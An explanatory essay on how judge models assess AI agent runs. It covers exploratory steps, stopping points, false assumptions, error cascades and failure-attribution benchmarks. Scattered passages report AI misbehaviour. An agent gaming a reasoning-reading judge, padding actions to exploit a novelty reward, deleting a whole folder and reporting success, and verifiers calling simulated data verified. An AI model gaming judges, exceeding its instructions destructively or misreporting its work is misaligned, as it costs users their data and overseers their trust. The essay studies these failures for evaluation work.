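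In *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a judge model classifies each action as critical, exploratory or noisy before the agent carries it out. A critical action closes a key gap, obtains necessary evidence or makes a required change. An exploratory action meaningfully reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible branch. A noisy action repeats earlier work, is irrelevant, breaks a constraint or goes in the wrong direction. If the judge classifies an action as noisy, the same model rewrites the action and the reasoning behind it.

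The judge scored 70.5% on a test set of 3,000 actions, compared with 59.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model tested. These scores are macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally so that a judge can't do well by handling only the common ones. The judge did best on software engineering (77.8%) and worst on web search (60.9%). On web-research questions, replacing the actions that the judge chose raised an agent's score from 40.9% to 48.1%. Replacing actions at random, just as often, raised it to 44.1%, so slightly more than half of the gain came from choosing the right actions to replace.

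The labels are the weak point, because the model that assigned them had read whole runs, and only successful ones, so it knew what each action had returned and whether the agent used it later. Suppose the labeller marked the 90% accurate diagnostic as exploratory when it pointed to B and noisy when it pointed to A. The diagnostic would then be noisy in 58% of the examples. A judge trained to choose the most likely label would call it noisy every time, and the system would replace it before it ran, losing the 30-point gain. The definition of an exploratory action ought to prevent this, since a test of a plausible branch counts whatever it finds, but only if the labeller isn't swayed by the result. In the search domain, 60% of the labelled actions were noisy. Sun and colleagues found real faults in the cases they inspected, such as agents that narrowed their searches to fit an untested guess.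 Some of the other actions labelled noisy were probably sensible searches that found nothing.

An agent could also learn to exploit this judge, because the judge reads the agent's reasoning as well as its action. For example, the agent could describe a repeated search as a test of a new hypothesis. Sun and colleagues trained agents on runs with verified results rather than directly on the judge's verdicts, which makes this kind of cheating less rewarding.

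A third approach rewards novelty. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write research proposals. Before writing, it can search the literature, simulate a debate between researchers or challenge an assumption. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to systematic hypothesis testing. In one version of the training, a language model scored every intermediate action from 1 to 5 on how much it differed from earlier actions and on how much it contributed to the final proposal. Kargupta and colleagues converted these scores to a scale from −1 to 1 and averaged them. Any available action the agent didn't take counted as −1.

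The last rule, which scores each unused action −1, is easy to exploit. Suppose an agent may take four intermediate actions, and its first two score 0.5 each. If it stops there, its average is (0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25. If it adds two nearly pointless actions that score −0.5 each, the average rises to 0. Under this part of the reward, any action that scores above −1 is better than stopping, so the agent has a reason to keep exploring after it knows enough. The novelty score also favours changing the subject over following up a promising lead. The contribution score depends on the final proposal, which may not reflect a search that ruled out a bad idea.

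Training with these scores had mixed effects. Another language model compared the agent's proposals with reference proposals reconstructed from funded projects. When the process scores made up half of the reward, the agent's proposals won on originality 61.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% when only the final proposal was rewarded. However, their win rate on predicted citations was lower, at 26.2% compared with 29.9%, and they covered a narrower range of research approaches. In a version of the agent that could take the same actions but not choose how adventurously to carry them out, adding the scores cut the originality win rate from 46.6% to 6.5%. Kargupta and colleagues reward only the final proposal in their main version.

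The reward used by Hua and colleagues may miss rare discoveries, the labels used by Sun and colleagues may mark unlucky steps as wasteful, and the novelty scores can reward mere activity. When an agent's outcomes can be checked, the method of Hua and colleagues seems the most sensible starting point, because it is the only one of the three that explicitly weighs a finding against the time it takes to get and use it.

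### When the agent should stop looking

Exploration that was useful at first can become wasteful, so the judge sometimes has to decide whether the agent stopped at the right time. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, June 2026) studied this with an agent that reads code but doesn't change it. The agent explored six real codebases for tasks such as describing the architecture or tracing how a feature works. It decided for itself when it understood enough to submit a conclusion, up to a limit of 100 turns. The study covered 408 runs with four language models. Language-model judges, rather than a hidden test, assessed whether the conclusion addressed the task, whether the code supported it and whether the agent had stopped at an appropriate point.

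A judge can't easily tell whether an agent stopped exploring at the right point, since the record doesn't show what it would have found in the next file. The agent's decision to stop is weak evidence that it knew enough, because the wording of the task strongly affects that decision. When Zhuo and Liu told the agent that it had a budget of 12 turns, it read fewer files and fewer lines of code with all four models. It also spent more time on each turn, although they could not tell whether the models were thinking harder or the servers were responding more slowly. The budget didn't make the code easier to understand, so some of these runs must have stopped too early or some of the runs without a stated budget too late.

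The value of information suggests a better test of an agent's stopping point than a judge's impression. An engineer could restart a sample of runs from the point where the agent stopped, make it read several more files, and compare the new conclusions with the old ones. If the conclusions rarely change, the agent is probably not stopping too early. To find out whether it stops too late, the engineer can ask for a conclusion at several earlier points and see when it settles. These tests require extra runs, and a stable conclusion may still be wrong, as the billing team's would have been if it had kept rereading its own plan.

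### Questions to ask about an exploratory step

In everyday use, a judge can approximate the value of information with three questions. It should answer the first two before it sees the step's result.

**What was uncertain?** At step 2 of the billing run, the planner did not know whether the stored times were wrong or the billing program converted them wrongly. The delivery log was relevant to that question. An agent that rereads a file already in its context usually has no such question to answer. A detour like the login page doesn't need to answer one, so the judge should ask what the agent could not do without that detour.

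**Which results would have changed the plan?** If the delivery log had shown the wrong dates, the planner would have had to look for the fault in the stored times instead of the billing program. Step 2 was therefore a good step whatever the log contained. The 60% accurate diagnostic fails this test because the agent would fix A after either result. The time and compute a step uses also matter. Reading one more file takes so little of either that a judge can be lenient, but an agent that wants to run an hour-long experiment should be able to name a result that would change its plan.

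**Did the agent adapt?** Adapting means acting in line with the result, which can mean staying on course. An agent pursuing A is right to continue if the diagnostic points to A, but continuing after it points to B wastes the diagnostic step unless the agent has a good reason to distrust the result. Sun and colleagues found agents that kept pursuing search candidates after the evidence had contradicted them, a failure this question would identify.

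It helps if the agent has to write down its answers to the first two questions before it takes the step. The judge can then compare what the agent said it would do with what it did, without guessing at its intentions afterwards. An agent could still invent an uncertainty to justify every step it wants to take, which a single step won't reveal but its record over many steps might. The 90% accurate diagnostic should change the plan 42% of the time, so if the uncertainties were real, an agent that ran ten independent diagnostics like that would have about a 4 in 1,000 chance of never changing its plan.

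## Recognising plausible steps that doom the task

Unlike exploratory steps, which often look worse than they are, step 3 of the billing run looks better than it is. The planner writes down a sensible belief about time zones, and the repair fails four steps later. To be useful during a run, a judge has to recognise such a step while the run still seems to be going well.

### How a sensible step closes off success

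The value of a point in a run depends on what has happened so far, how the agent behaves from there, and how many steps it has left. A step can look fine and still make any of these worse.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in which agents browsed websites, ran operating-system commands, queried databases and controlled simulated robot arms. One of their seven categories of failure is the false assumption, where an agent relies on something that is usually true without checking that it is true in the case at hand. The agent typically commits to the assumption early, reuses it in later steps, and then takes its own intermediate results as confirmation. The planner's note follows this pattern. The coder bases both the conversion and the tests on it, and at step 6 the passing tests seem to confirm it.

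An assumption does less harm if it causes a visible error. In one of the database examples, an agent assumes that every table has a `created_at` column. A database normally rejects a query that names a missing column, so the agent finds out quickly. In another, an agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis reuses that table. The later queries all run, but they return believable totals that are too high.

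A flawed strategy uses up the steps the agent has left. Suppose an agent has to find the most upvoted answer in a forum thread and reads the comments newest first. It may read each comment correctly, but it is unlikely to find the right one unless it changes the sort order. In Wang, Bai and colleagues' version of this example, the agent ends up citing a comment with few votes. A judge that only checks whether each step carries out the plan competently would pass every step. Planning errors were the most common label in the study's failed runs, at 64.9% for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. However, a language model assigned those labels, and the researchers compared it with a human annotator on only 40 runs.

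An irreversible action permanently changes the environment the agent has to work in. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs, which its operator can always roll back by cutting the conversation back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which may be impossible to undo. For example, an agent moving a database might delete the backup before the transfer has finished. The deletion will look like routine cleanup if the transfer succeeds, but nobody can restore the data if it fails. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

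The planner's note and the deleted backup prevent success in different senses. The value when agent $\pi$ continues from history $h_t$ is $V_\pi(h_t)$. After the note, $V_\pi(h_t)$ is low for the billing team, but $\max_\pi V_\pi(h_t)$, the value for the best agent that could take over, is still high because that agent would open a stored record. Once the transfer has failed without a backup, the maximum is also zero. A judge deciding whether a step has doomed the task therefore needs to know both whether success is still possible and whether this agent is likely to recover.

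### Where mistakes begin

Rahman and colleagues' corpus for TRAVERSE shows how such mistakes start and spread. Of its 2,518 runs, 1,851 are command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, which they call computer use, and these average 33 steps. Another 565 are repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench and its variants, averaging 28 steps, and 102 are biological data analyses from BixBench, averaging 10. The software and computer-use agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents.

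Human annotators marked the wrong steps, but only the first mistake in each science run. Language models then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the software and computer-use runs into 78 types, grouped into ten families. About nine in ten of the wrong steps come from computer use, so the combined figures mostly describe agents working at a command line.

The models also marked each mistake as a root (a fresh error) or a cascade (a consequence of an earlier one). If annotators marked the coder's conversion at step 4 of the billing run as a mistake, it would be a cascade from the planner's note. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data analyses, gives a useful test for cascades. A step is a cascade if it is reasonable given the result it inherited, contains no new error, and would probably have been right if that result had been right. Step 4 passes because adding two hours would have been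 correct if the times had been in UTC.

Five of the families show the pattern. The last column multiplies the number of mistakes in each family by its root share.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share that are roots | Approximate number of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as invalid or repeated commands | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning, such as false assumptions | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
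| Tools and environment, such as a missing program | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that action faults are mostly symptoms of earlier faulty beliefs and assumptions. The percentages support this, but action faults are so common that they are still the root cause more often than any other family of faults. The breakdown of first mistakes is better evidence for their view. Reasoning and planning account for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes, while action accounts for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A judge who finds a string of failed commands should therefore check earlier steps for a false belief, but shouldn't assume there is one.

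These figures depend on how well the models classified the mistakes. Two models agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on the family of a mistake, 0.64 on whether it was a root or a cascade, and only 0.30 on its exact type. Rahman and colleagues report that a flawed strategy was the most common type, but they advise against drawing conclusions from single types.

### Why errors come in clusters

A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software engineering, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Root mistakes also made up a smaller share of all mistakes as a run went on, falling from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last.

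Errors would cluster even if they had no effect on one another, so this pattern doesn't prove that each error causes the next. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that in the tenth run, on a much harder task, each step has a 50% chance. All the runs are equally long, and no step affects any other. If a researcher pools the steps from all the runs, the chance of an error is about 4.6% after a correct step and about 37% after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues' figures probably reflect both this effect and errors that do cause later ones, but we can't tell from them alone how much each contributes.

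*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 real Python projects. The agent started a new conversation for each request and worked on the code left by the previous ones. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results. A request failed about twice as often on code that contained an undetected mistake as on code that didn't. The failure rate was also 9 to 19 percentage points higher than for the same request starting from the human developers' code, so the difficulty of the request can't explain the gap.

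Cuadron and Gupta also checked whether agents write code that is harder to build on. It seems they don't, because when the earlier code had passed its hidden tests, every model did almost as well on agent-written code as on human-written code, within 4 points. The damage came from mistakes that nobody had caught, and it grew as they accumulated. With Claude Opus 5.5, the next request failed 3.5% of the time when no earlier request had failed, 6.4% after one failure and 21.9% after three or more. This is much smaller than the 11- to 14-fold increase in Rahman and colleagues' data. Their data covers single steps rather than whole requests, but Cuadron and Gupta's controlled measurement is a better guide to how much harm an inherited mistake does.

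### Unnoticed mistakes and silent endings

Rahman and colleagues had language models read each agent's reasoning after its first mistake, looking for any sign that it knew it had gone wrong. The models found no such sign in 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. When agents did notice, they were usually reacting to an error message. When there was no visible error, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. An agent could notice a mistake without writing about it, so these figures describe only what the agent's reasoning shows.

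Most failed runs also end on a step that looks correct. In 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, annotators had labelled the last step correct. A figure in the same paper gives 83.5% overall, with 70.7% for software and 87.6% for computer use. This is weaker evidence than it seems that judges can't rely on the end of a run, because part of it follows from the labelling. Annotators marked no mistake at all in about half of the failed software runs and 43% of the failed computer-use runs, and such a run has to end on a correct step. Among failed runs with a marked mistake, roughly 40% in software and nearly 80% in computer use ended on a step labelled correct. A judge can therefore infer little from a correct last step in computer use, while in software a marked mistake is somewhat more likely to be visible at the end.

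### Software agents and computer-use agents

Software agents missed their first mistake in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks where they made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback agents get. In software work, a failing test or an error trace can reveal a mistake the agent missed in its reasoning, and a passing test can confirm the repair. A command-line task often lacks such feedback, so an agent may detect that something is wrong without being able to tell whether its fix worked. In the small set of science runs, agents tended to miss the mistake and fail the task.

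Within each field, agents that noticed a mistake and agents that didn't had success rates within two points of each other. Combining the fields makes agents that notice their mistakes appear to do worse, but only because most of the noticing happens in computer use, where success is rare anyway.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the feedback in these runs, and the two fields differ in other ways. Software runs with a mistake contained about 3 wrong steps on average, while computer-use runs with a mistake contained between 7 and 8, which could reflect harder tasks as well as poorer feedback. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery, noticing and the contrast between fields directional, because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

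Cuadron and Gupta did vary the feedback. When they told an agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work, it fixed between a tenth and a third of its mistakes, depending on the model. When they named the failing test, it fixed between a quarter and a half. This kind of feedback requires a test that can detect the mistake. The billing run had tests, but they passed despite the mistake.

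### Signs a judge can look for at the time

The planner's note should attract attention because it is an unsourced claim that other agents will rely on. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of agent teams back to the point where the fault entered, which was a median of 18% of the way through the run. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, and in 37 of those the fault entered before the step that Zhang and colleagues' annotators had marked as decisive. Usually a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step only acted on it.

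In 72% of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents that did replan usually changed their next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form. A language model did the tracing, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have not measured how well it agrees with people who follow the same instructions. Its answers fell within one step of the existing human labels in 59% of the Who&When runs, but the model and the human labellers were marking slightly different things.

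The billing run is among the other 28%, so the missing source is the only warning in its log. Wang, Wen and colleagues suggest a rule that agents store no claim without a source. They judged this kind of control the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other kind, but did not rerun the agents to test it.

A claim can have a source that doesn't support it. In one of the web examples from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent reads "126 records found" on a report page and takes it for the total number of reviews. Checking every claim against its source would slow an agent down, so a judge should concentrate on claims that many later steps will reuse and that no later step will test.

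Agreement among agents shouldn't reassure the judge either. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how agents adopt a false statement from their shared context until it becomes a stable false consensus. In the billing run, one agent believes the note at step 3 and all three act on it by step 7, without anyone producing new evidence in between.

Checking only early steps can miss many errors. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that more than 57% of the errors that caused later ones in research agents from Google and OpenAI came in the first third of the run, but an open-source system made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

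An action that is hard to undo deserves a check at any point in the task. A judge can usually recognise the obvious cases, such as deleting, overwriting, paying, sending and submitting, from the action alone. Judging such an action is harder when the instructions call for it. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions went from archiving a single file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. The jump in scope suggested that the instruction might be wrong, and the agent could have asked before acting.

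Some commitments take more work to correct as the task goes on. Correcting the planner's note at step 3 would require editing one line. After step 5, it would also require rewriting the conversion and the tests, and after step 7 the reviewer has already submitted the repair. A judge that lets the note pass at step 3 should therefore look again for evidence supporting it before the reviewer submits.

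The remaining sign is a check that would pass even if the assumption behind it were false. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption is true, $a$ the chance that the check passes if it is true, and $b$ the chance that it passes if it is false. After a pass, the probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose the planner is 80% sure of its note. The coder's tests rely on the same note, so they pass equally often whether it is true or false. Then $a = b$, and the probability stays at 80%. A test on a late-evening sale whose date the shop has confirmed might pass 95% of the time if the note is true and 5% if it is false, so passing it would raise the probability to about 99%. At step 5, a judge can work out that the coder's tests wouldn't fail if the times were already local, even without knowing what the database contains.

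Agents often check their work against something that contains the same mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which agents wrote and tested engineering simulation programs but submitted work that failed. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculation the agent checked it against shared an unvalidated assumption or error. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) explains how this can happen when one model writes both the code and the tests. The faulty code is in the model's context when it writes the tests, so the tests can repeat the fault.

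An agent passing its own tests is weak evidence that its work is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents extend a program in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, the figure fell to 24.5%. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time if the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% if it had failed.

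Having another agent do the check helps only if that agent forms its own view of the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that a separate tester can inherit the builder's misunderstanding by reading its code, reasons or tests, and that two agents built on the same model may share blind spots even if neither reads the other's work. The billing team's reviewer similarly inherits the planner's mistake by reading the plan.

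## Deciding what the judge gets to see

More context helps a judge only if some of it is independent of the mistake, and none of the context given to the billing team's reviewer was. Whoever sets up a judge has to decide what to leave out of its input as well as what to include.

### What a judge may lack

A judge of a single step may not see the overall plan, the results of earlier steps, the other agents' instructions, the state of the environment, the later steps or the outcome. In step 5 of the billing run, the coder writes tests for the new conversion. The table adds the missing information one piece at a time for a judge of that step. At first, the judge sees only the coder's turn and passes the step because the tests match the code.

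| Added to the judge's input | What the judge learns | Likely verdict on step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | According to the planner, stored times are in UTC | Pass, with more confidence |
| Earlier results | Neither the ticket nor the delivery log mentions a time zone | The tests are only as good as an unsupported claim |
| Other agents' instructions | The reviewer only compares the plan, the code and the tests | The tests are the last chance to catch a false note, so they need a sale with a confirmed date |
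| State of the environment | A stored record is in local time | The tests expect wrong dates |
| Later steps | The tests pass and the reviewer submits the repair | No change, since these tests pass whether or not the note is true |
| Outcome | The hidden test fails | No change, but the judge may be tempted to blame the coder |

Showing the judge the plan makes the verdict worse, because the judge becomes more confident without any new evidence. The stored record changes the verdict most, but it isn't in the log, so the judge can see it only if it can query the database. The coder had never seen the record, so the record doesn't prove that the coder was careless. But the coder could have found it with one query, and a judge can fairly count that against the step.

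### The whole log, single steps or halves

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a log a judge should read at once. They gave GPT-4o the 184 failed logs in Who&When and asked it which agent caused each failure and at which step the decisive error occurred. The logs come from 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents, and its 58 logs run from 5 to 130 steps.

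Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step procedure, it receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to contain a mistake. In binary search, it says which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats until one step is left. They ran each procedure both with and without giving the judge the correct answer to the question the agents were working on.

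The accuracy figures below are averages over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer. The token counts, which measure how much text the model processed, are for the Magentic-One logs.

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |

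The best results for identifying the agent at fault (53.5%) and the exact step (14.2%) come from different procedures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much the judge reads. Comparing all the agents helps the judge decide which was most at fault, but a step-by-step judge may stop before it has read what the others did. Concentrating on a short passage helps the judge find the exact step, because language models often struggle to retrieve a detail from a long text.

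Step-by-step judging's advantage on steps is less solid than it looks from the averages. It comes mostly from the automatically assembled teams when the judge had the correct answer, where step-by-step scored 25.5% and all-at-once 12.5%. Without the answer, all three procedures scored between 13.5% and 16.6% on those teams, below the 19.1% expected from a random guess. On Magentic-One, the step scores range from 3.5% to 8.8%, which means the judge found the right step in only about two to five logs.

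The ranking also depends on how precise the answer has to be. When a prediction within five steps of the label counted as right, all-at-once was more accurate on Magentic-One, at 43.1% compared with 33.6% for step-by-step. In a combination of the two procedures, the judge first read the whole log to name an agent, then went step by step through that agent's actions only. This found the exact step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step alone, but used about 149,000 tokens.

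These judges were too inaccurate to rely on for any single log, but their errors partly cancelled out over many. All three procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. Even in 2025, a developer could probably have used them to decide which agent to improve first.

### Rebuilding the links between steps

A log lists steps in order, but each step depends more on some earlier steps than on others. The coder's tests depend on the planner's note and hardly at all on the delivery log. Several methods published between August and October 2026 have a language model first work out these dependencies, then search them for the decisive error.

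In *DCFA*, short for dual-view causal-inspired failure attribution, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a link from one step to a later one only if a model judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about. They then score each step by an imagined correction. If $S_i$ is how closely the predicted final answer matches the right one after the first $i$ steps have been corrected, step $i$ scores

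$$\Delta S_i = S_i - S_{i-1}$$

The steps after $i$ keep their original wording, so the error can be attributed to the wrong step. In the billing run, correcting only steps 1 to 3 leaves the coder's faulty conversion in place. If the method is applied literally, the score would rise at step 4, when the code is corrected, although the decisive error is at step 3.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the information each step used. A model then goes forward again and marks where a deviation enters, spreads or gets corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces at most four candidate steps, and for each the model judges, without rerunning the agents, whether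 a minimal repair would have made the run succeed.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is useful because it tests a graph method and a plain step-by-step judge with the same recent model. The table gives the share of logs in which each method found the exact step.

| Method | Model | Has the correct answer | Assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
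| Step by step, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | Claude Opus 5 | No | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Graph, *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | Claude Opus 5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Graph, Wang, Wang and colleagues | Best of six | Yes | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| Graph, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Much of the progress since 2025 came from better models. Reading step by step, Claude Opus 5 did nearly three times as well as GPT-4o had. Adding the graph raised the score by about 13 points on the assembled teams and about 3 points on Magentic-One, or two logs out of 58. Wang, Wang and colleagues' figures aren't strictly comparable because their method uses the correct answer. Their best scores also come from two different models, and the averages over all six models are 44.8% and 20.7%.

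Liao and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence for the graphs because they used the same model as Zhang and colleagues. When GPT-4o picked the candidate steps without the graph and the rest of the method stayed the same, accuracy on the assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. However, the method also contains rules about whom to blame, for example when one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. These rules may match the habits of Who&When's annotators but work less well on other people's runs. The method may also be tuned to GPT-4o, since three newer open models scored only about 40% with it on the assembled teams.

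In *DeFA* (2026), which pools all 184 logs, step-by-step judges found the exact step containing the error in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. The 60% figure is weak evidence of skill because most of these logs are short. In a nine-step log, a random guess lands within three steps of a randomly placed error 63% of the time.

None of these methods gives the judge new facts. In the billing run, a graph could help the judge trace the submitted repair back through the tests and the code to the planner's note, but not find the stored record that disproves the note.

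### Full and partial logs

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read first. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer can't reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. For TraceElephant they recorded the complete input of every step, each agent's instructions and tools, and the design of the system. They then removed parts of this record and measured how well a judge did without them. The judge in the table could search the log with tools and had the correct answer.

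| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No task or system description | 57% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the increase from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement. That is a relative gain; the absolute gain is 13 points, and the judge still misses the step in 70% of cases. Without the inputs, a judge can't distinguish an agent that misread good information from one that received bad information. In the billing run, the coder's input contains the planner's note, so a judge that reads it can detect that the coder was following the plan.

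All-at-once reading also identified the exact step more often than step-by-step reading here, 28.1% to 16.7%, the reverse of the result in Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that their logs are too long for step-by-step judging because the judge's input keeps growing until the model can't use it well. An engineer should therefore probably test both on their own logs.

Even the full record did little to help the judge find the mistakes that are hardest to notice. In Magentic-One runs, the judge found the step with the decisive error 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues point out that early planning errors often show no symptom until much later.

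### Detecting faults versus flagging a lot

All the runs in Who&When and TraceElephant failed, so these benchmarks can't measure how often a judge would find fault with a good run. Hadi Mohammadi built a test for this in *trajectory-judge*. It simulates a customer-support desk where the agent must follow a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, issue a refund or escalate the case, and reply. A script follows the procedure perfectly to produce 100 clean runs. A program then makes a single edit to a clean run, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replays the result in the simulated desk. This gives 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, each paired with the clean run it came from.

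Paired discrimination is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\hat{y}(\tau_k) - \hat{y}(\tau_k^0)\right]$$

Here $\tau_k$ is a faulty run, $\tau_k^0$ is its clean original, and $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores 0 on average.

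Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only the customer's request and that reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because their input was identical, so its paired discrimination was zero. Its flags depended on the type of case. For example, it objected to 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Under the same instruction, an 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but its paired discrimination was about zero.

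The larger model's two setups differed in both what it could read and what it had to do, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations on the faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps to catch these faults, but its instruction also made a difference. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it flagged every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked an eligibility check. It flagged only 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code, and 6 of 50 in which the agent fetched the order again instead of the policy.

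Seeing every step didn't make the model check the reply properly either. One kind of fault adds an invented promise to the end of the reply, in one of four wordings. The step-checking judge caught a promise about a voucher in all 8 runs, but caught the other three wordings in only 1 of 42. In one case it went through all six steps, found them correct and ignored a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription nobody had mentioned. Checking the reply separately against the record seems the obvious remedy, but Mohammadi didn't try it.

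The perfect score on unchanged replies probably overstates how well a judge that sees the steps would do in practice. The test covers one simulated desk, two small models and scripted runs with a single planted fault. In 75 of the faulty runs the refund is wrong but the reply still states the right amount, which gives that judge an extra clue. When the 14-billion-parameter model worked the desk itself for 60 runs, fixed rules found 13 faulty ones, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, along with 4 of the 47 runs the rules had passed. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. The reply-only judge's zero on unchanged replies is much more reliable, because no model can detect a difference that isn't in its input.

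### Giving the judge subgoals

Even a judge that sees the whole log needs to know what counts as progress. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a list of subgoals for each of 305 desktop-computer tasks. For a task that asks for a quarterly business review, the subgoals include creating a workbook, adding calculated totals and inserting a chart. A language model drafts the subgoals and people correct them. Each task has about nine on average, and the agent has to complete them in order.

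For every step, the judge answers up to four questions: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, and, if it is, whether the step makes progress on it and whether the step completes it. An answer counts only if the earlier answers were right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with more than 67,000 human labels, which took over 5,000 hours to collect. The scores are macro-F1, and the human column shows how well one person's labels match another's.

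| Question | People | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge nearly matched people on what a step was for and whether it finished the job, but did much worse on feasibility and progress. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that these last two questions are more subjective, since a menu option can seem not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu. Seeing the later steps did not solve the problem, because the judge already had the complete run with all its screenshots. It was also too optimistic. People called the subgoal infeasible 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning.

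The method could have helped the billing team if the list had included "find out how the program stores its times", because a judge could then have seen that the planner wrote the note without completing that subgoal. But somebody has to think of the subgoal first, and a planner who takes UTC for granted probably won't. A fixed list also suits the tasks in OSWorld-Pro better than it suits debugging, because OSWorld-Pro includes only tasks whose subgoals depend on one another in sequence.

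### Telling the judge how the run ended

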